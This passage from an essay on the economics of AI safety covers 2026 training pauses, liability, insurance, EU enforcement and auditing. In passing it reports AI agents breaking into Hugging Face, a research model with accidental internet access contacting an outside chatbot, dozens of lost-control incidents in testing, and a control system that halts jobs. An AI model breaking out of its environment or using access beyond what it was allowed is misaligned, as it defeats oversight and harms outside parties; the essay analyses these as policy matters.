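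Refusal training can reduce performance more. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that it lowered reasoning models' scores on mathematics and science problems. Training on bare refusals lowered scores about four times as much as training on safe answers that included reasoning. The researchers added the safety training to models that had already learned to reason, so their result may not apply to developers who train for both from the start.

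Figures for overhead and false refusals also leave out what a company loses by not releasing a product. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A filter that adds 1% to running costs is a small disadvantage in Kokotajlo's category of cost, but it may be a large one in his category of date if the company won't sell a model until the filter is good enough.

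### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, which a thief could use to run a copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

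Besides causing a delay, caution has taken up staff time. Business Today reports that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continues.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled how much a 42-day delay to one training run would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate is two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

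The figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own loss. A company loses ground when its rivals release something better while it waits. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its next product came out six weeks late, it would lose half the lead, even if the forecast for the world as a whole barely changed.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that may slow its progress more. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if adopted throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's forecasting model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay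 superintelligence by 37 days. The short wait causes more delay than the long pause because it recurs with every new model.

A month's delay could matter between companies that are only a few months apart. According to thezvi, Anthropic treats using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan in its prospectus, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. If Anthropic waits and its rivals don't, it slows that work.

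OpenAI paused twice, both times after something had gone wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company stopped some frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says it did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

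The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the pause and the safeguards that followed. A configuration error had given a research model limited internet access, and according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the model had contacted an outside chatbot. Frontier training now runs without internet access. A central system must approve every research job before a model can produce output, and it can halt a job within 35 seconds. If that system fails, frontier research stops until it recovers, so OpenAI has accepted some risk of further interruptions.

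Because both companies slowed down, neither fell behind the other by the full length of its own pause. Anthropic paused for at least six weeks, while the other company's August pause lasted about two weeks and its September pause 11 days. If pauses of different kinds can be added together, the difference is about two and a half weeks. Competitors that didn't pause gained more on both companies.

### Looking for the commercial damage

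OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that the shift towards safety would have a cost and would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had more reason to be exact because it was selling shares. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Anthropic's prospectus as warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The same post describes an earlier, longer delay, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so.

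Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Revenue rose 45%, to $16.8 billion, which thezvi considers disappointing by the company's own standards. The explanations he lists include data retention issues with Fable, customers' dislike of several Opus models, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The delay to pretraining began after the quarter ended, so it can't have contributed. Holding back Mythos might have, but its effect can't be separated from the other factors using these figures.

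OpenAI gained ground on Anthropic in that quarter, even though both of its pauses began then. This is weak evidence that a developer can pause without losing much ground, because stopping training in September affects the following winter's products, and Astra was already well advanced in August.

Anthropic's loss can be roughly estimated by assuming that its revenue would otherwise keep growing by 45% a quarter. If the delay pushed that growth back by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower, or some $2.7 billion in a quarter with revenue like the third's. A setback of only two or three days would lower revenue by about 1%. The larger figure is probably too high, since Anthropic kept releasing products in November and many customers will go on using them, but it could be too low if those who switch to a rival never return.

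Neither figure would put Anthropic out of business. The company had $131 billion on hand, and outside money weakens the link between a firm's recent results and its survival (see the section on markets).

Investors' reaction is hard to interpret. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The post adds that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would have set Anthropic back very little.

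Amodei argues that caution can win business as well as lose it. He describes a "race to the top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts talented people because of it, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company trying to lead on safety from the front of the capabilities race speeds up that race.

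Anthropic's success is consistent with Amodei's account but doesn't confirm it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, described it in September as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. A developer known for safety can clearly do well. But Anthropic's customers also got some of the most capable models available, so their spending doesn't show how much they would pay for caution alone. To find out, someone would have to offer buyers two equally capable models at different prices, one of which had a record of fewer serious errors. Even that test would measure demand for reliability, which benefits the buyer, rather than demand for restraint that protects other people.

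### Paying together

People at frontier AI companies mostly doubt that one company can bear the competitive disadvantage of caution for long. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic also argues that a laboratory that stops alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. It therefore proposes that several laboratories in different countries begin a pause together, with verification.

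Separate promises of caution from each company would not be enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs predictable, verifiable pacing and not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In the race model, team A could take every precaution if team B credibly promised to keep its own safety level at 0.8, but A can't rely on that promise without a way to check it.

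OpenAI proposes shared standards that would require more safeguards at each new level of capability, so that cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. As a first step, it has published its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considers the data competitively sensitive. In the race model, publishing capabilities without a binding limit raises the chance of disaster, because a team takes fewer precautions when it can see that its rival is close.

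## Who bears the rare large loss

If developers had to pay for all the damage their systems caused, they would need less outside pressure to be careful. But other people often bear most of a very large loss, and it may come years after the developer saved money by taking less care. Caution is therefore more likely to survive competition when developers bear more of the loss themselves, and bear it sooner.

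Robustness is worth buying for a company only if

c < p × L × s,

where c is its yearly cost, p is the yearly chance of the disaster it would prevent, L is the total loss and s is the share of that loss the company bears. For society as a whole, s is 1.

Suppose protection costs a firm 2% of its value each year and prevents a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The disaster would do damage worth three times the firm's value, all of it to outsiders, who can sue. Bankruptcy would limit what the firm pays to its own value, a third of the damage. For that 2% a year, protection reduces society's expected losses by 3% of the firm's value but the firm's own by only 1%.

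After 20 years, about 82% of unprotected firms have had no disaster, and each is about 49% larger than a protected rival with otherwise equal growth. Even with bankrupt firms counted as zero, unprotected firms are 22% larger on average than protected ones. The reckless investors in the section on markets went broke because they bore their own losses, but here the victims bear two thirds of the losses.

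With these figures, protection benefits society if the yearly risk is above 0.67%, but a firm will buy it unprompted only if the risk is above 2%. A history without losses does little to show where the risk falls relative to these two thresholds, as with the landslide risk on the mountain road.

### When all the unprotected firms fail together

The calculation changes if one disaster would hit every unprotected firm at once, perhaps because they all rely on the same flawed software. There is still an 82% chance of no disaster in 20 years. But if one comes, the protected firms can take over their rivals' customers.

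If protected firms hold a share m of the market and inherit the rest, each becomes worth 1/m times as much. Protection is then worth p/m a year, so it pays when m is below p/c, which is one half in the example. If protected firms held only 10% of the market, each would gain an average of 10% of its value a year from protection, five times what it spends.

A protected firm may have to wait a long time to take over the customers of failed rivals. Half the time, the first disaster takes more than 69 years, and by then the protected firm would be about a quarter the size of an unprotected one. The customers may also disappear. Trout (2025) warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A government might also rescue the careless firms because the economy depends on them. In the race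 models, a disaster ruins everyone, so the careful firm gains no customers.

### Liability and firms too poor to pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how people and firms behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. If they are neutral towards risk, they choose the level of care x that minimizes

x + P(x) × min(y, h),

where P(x) is the chance of an accident, y is their assets and h is the harm. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care, and they also take up activities they should avoid. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

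Whether a firm takes a precaution can depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose an accident would cause damages equal to the firm's value, and a precaution costing 0.9% of that value a year cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm an expected 0.8% a year, which is less than it costs. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the precaution saves the full 1% and is worth buying.

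Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, prefers strict liability because courts tend to judge care by what is normal in the industry. If every developer skips the same precaution, a court may find none of them negligent.

Trout also asked which AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Those figures are out of date, since Anthropic now has several times $20 billion on hand. Bankruptcy still limits what smaller developers would pay, and what any developer would pay for a much larger disaster.

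Trout concludes that a lack of assets isn't the industry's main problem. A startup that falls behind can lose its investors within months, so its managers worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. Larger damages awards would do little to change their priorities if they came years later.

Lawsuits over smaller incidents can reach a company sooner, while it can still pay. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and OpenAI's disregard for safety a public nuisance. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press,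 2026).

The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the profits they would have to give up could be far larger than these penalties. In the example, a firm that had to give back what it saved by skipping protection would lose its advantage, and nobody would have to estimate L.

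OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If so, a judgment against OpenAI alone would put it at a disadvantage to rivals with the same problem, unless they expected similar judgments. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to chatbot users. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

### Compulsory insurance

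Firms that can't pay for a disaster have little reason to insure against it. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium pays for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. A law can require firms to buy the insurance, which replaces a rare loss with a yearly premium they pay even if the disaster never happens.

The table applies this to the earlier example, assuming full cover and premiums equal to the expected damage. It shows each firm's average yearly cost as a share of its value.

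| Arrangement | Unprotected firm | Protected firm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without insurance | 1% | 2% |
| Insurer can see who is protected | 3% | 2% |
| Insurer can't tell, and charges everyone 3% | 3% | 5% |

In the second row, the protected firm grows faster and is about 22% larger after 20 years. In the third row, compulsory insurance makes the outcome worse because the firm no longer risks its own assets and gets no discount for being careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this holds more generally. When insurers can't observe care, requiring firms to hold minimum assets may work better.

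Some insurers watch their clients closely. Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduces large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. They found a weak effect at best on routine pollution, and some insured firms polluted more.

Trout recommends a narrow requirement that a few major AI developers insure against catastrophes with a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. Competing insurers might underprice their policies to win customers, and each would hesitate to fund safety research that also helped the others.

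Trout expects insurers to either refuse such cover or charge more than 10% of the maximum payout each year. For $20 billion of cover, that is over $2 billion, or about 3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the true risk of a full payout were 1% a year, the expected loss would account for about a tenth of that premium. The insurer doesn't know the risk either, so it plans for a bad case and passes its own price of robustness on to the developer.

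### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers are excluding AI from their policies more often than they are adding cover for it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts similar clauses in policies for company directors and professional services. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability cover.

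The change is incomplete. In April, the law firm Jones Day wrote in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many traditional policies still covered AI losses, while insurers had begun marketing separate AI policies. In September, Rosanes described the market in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) as split on coverage, with no clear standard.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But the industry can't price a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once.

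Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, they will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If all the clients use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but the insurer needs fifty times the reserves. The same problem of correlated errors made small protection budgets unsafe.

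Most of these policies protect businesses that use AI rather than the developers. An exclusion leaves the business to bear the loss, which gives it more reason to pay for a reliable model, but only if it knows about the exclusion. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) interviewed the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally, who says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies.

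### Standards that bind every rival

If the law makes every firm in the example buy protection, all of them spend 2% a year and none gains a lead by going without. The rule works even for firms too poor to pay damages. But the regulator must know which precautions are worth taking, as Shavell points out, and firms that comply still don't pay for the harm that remains.

The rule also works only if firms expect to lose more by breaking it than they save. In the example, an unprotected firm is better off by 1% of its value a year. If it is worth ten times its yearly revenue, as a fast-growing technology company may be, that is 10% of revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The firm would profit from breaking the rule even if it paid the maximum fine every year. For a firm worth only twice its revenue, the advantage is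 2% of revenue, and the maximum fine would deter it if the yearly chance of being caught were above two-thirds. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, which could cost the firm much more than a fine.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and made its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By early December, the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It may not open them until January.

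Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer with a badly secured test environment breaks no rule until a model escapes, so the law works more like liability than a minimum standard. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) notes that Article 55 requires providers of high-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

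The United States has no equivalent federal law. Its main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX have joined. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* describes the accord as voluntary and apparently without legal force, and says President Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. A company that finds its rivals cutting corners can therefore stop complying without breaking the law.

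### Audits that buyers can trust

An audit could let a careful firm charge more if buyers had no other way to tell it from a careless one. The audit's value depends on how often careless firms pass. In the example, a protected firm needs to earn an extra 1% of its value a year to keep up. If every protected firm passes and no unprotected firm does, the certificate has to bring in 1%. If half the unprotected firms also pass, it has to bring in 2%, and if nine in ten pass, 10%. But buyers would pay less for the certificate as more unprotected firms passed.

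In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second relies less on the company's own statements. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth was feasible as of January 2026. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems keep changing.

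Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying auditors in other ways and having a body that can withdraw their accreditation. The White House accord includes neither measure. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different checks.

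Even a reliable certificate has limited value when the danger is to outsiders, because buyers pay mainly for their own safety. Shavell argues that when a firm's customers bear the risk and understand it, they already reward careful sellers, and compulsory insurance or minimum asset requirements tend to do more harm than good. When outsiders bear the risk, someone else has to insist on an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits from their suppliers.

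### Newcomers and outsiders

All these rules can protect established companies from competition. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.03% of revenue for a company of Anthropic's current size and 20% for one with revenue of $100 million. The companies that signed the White House accord also plan to develop standards together, and they have an interest in choosing ones they already meet.

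Requiring firms to hold large assets can also exclude newcomers who ought to be allowed in. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who could easily pay for the expected loss. Compulsory insurance would let them in if an insurer would cover them. If insurers refuse to cover AI catastrophes, requiring insurance would effectively ban every developer that can't cover the loss itself.

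Exempting small developers would avoid this, but they have the least to lose in a disaster. The case for an exemption is stronger if their models are also less dangerous, so a rule based on what a model can do makes more sense than one based on company size.

A strict standard can also be wasteful. If the yearly risk in the example were 0.3% instead of 1%, every firm would have to spend 2% of its value to prevent an expected loss of 0.9%.

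The EU can set conditions for companies that sell there, but a rival developer that stays out of the European market can ignore them. Enforcement may also cause a dispute with a developer's home government. Bloomberg notes that Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

Rules that cover only part of an industry can still prevent most of the harm. Suppose there are ten equal firms, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of disaster. If eight of them have to buy protection, the yearly chance of a disaster somewhere falls from about 10% to 2%. The other two grow faster, and if neither has a disaster, their combined market share rises from 20% to about 27% in 20 years. The rule becomes less effective as they grow, but slowly enough to leave years to extend it to them. However, if a single disaster could ruin all ten firms and their customers, the remaining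 2% yearly risk would mean a one-in-three chance of such a disaster within those 20 years.
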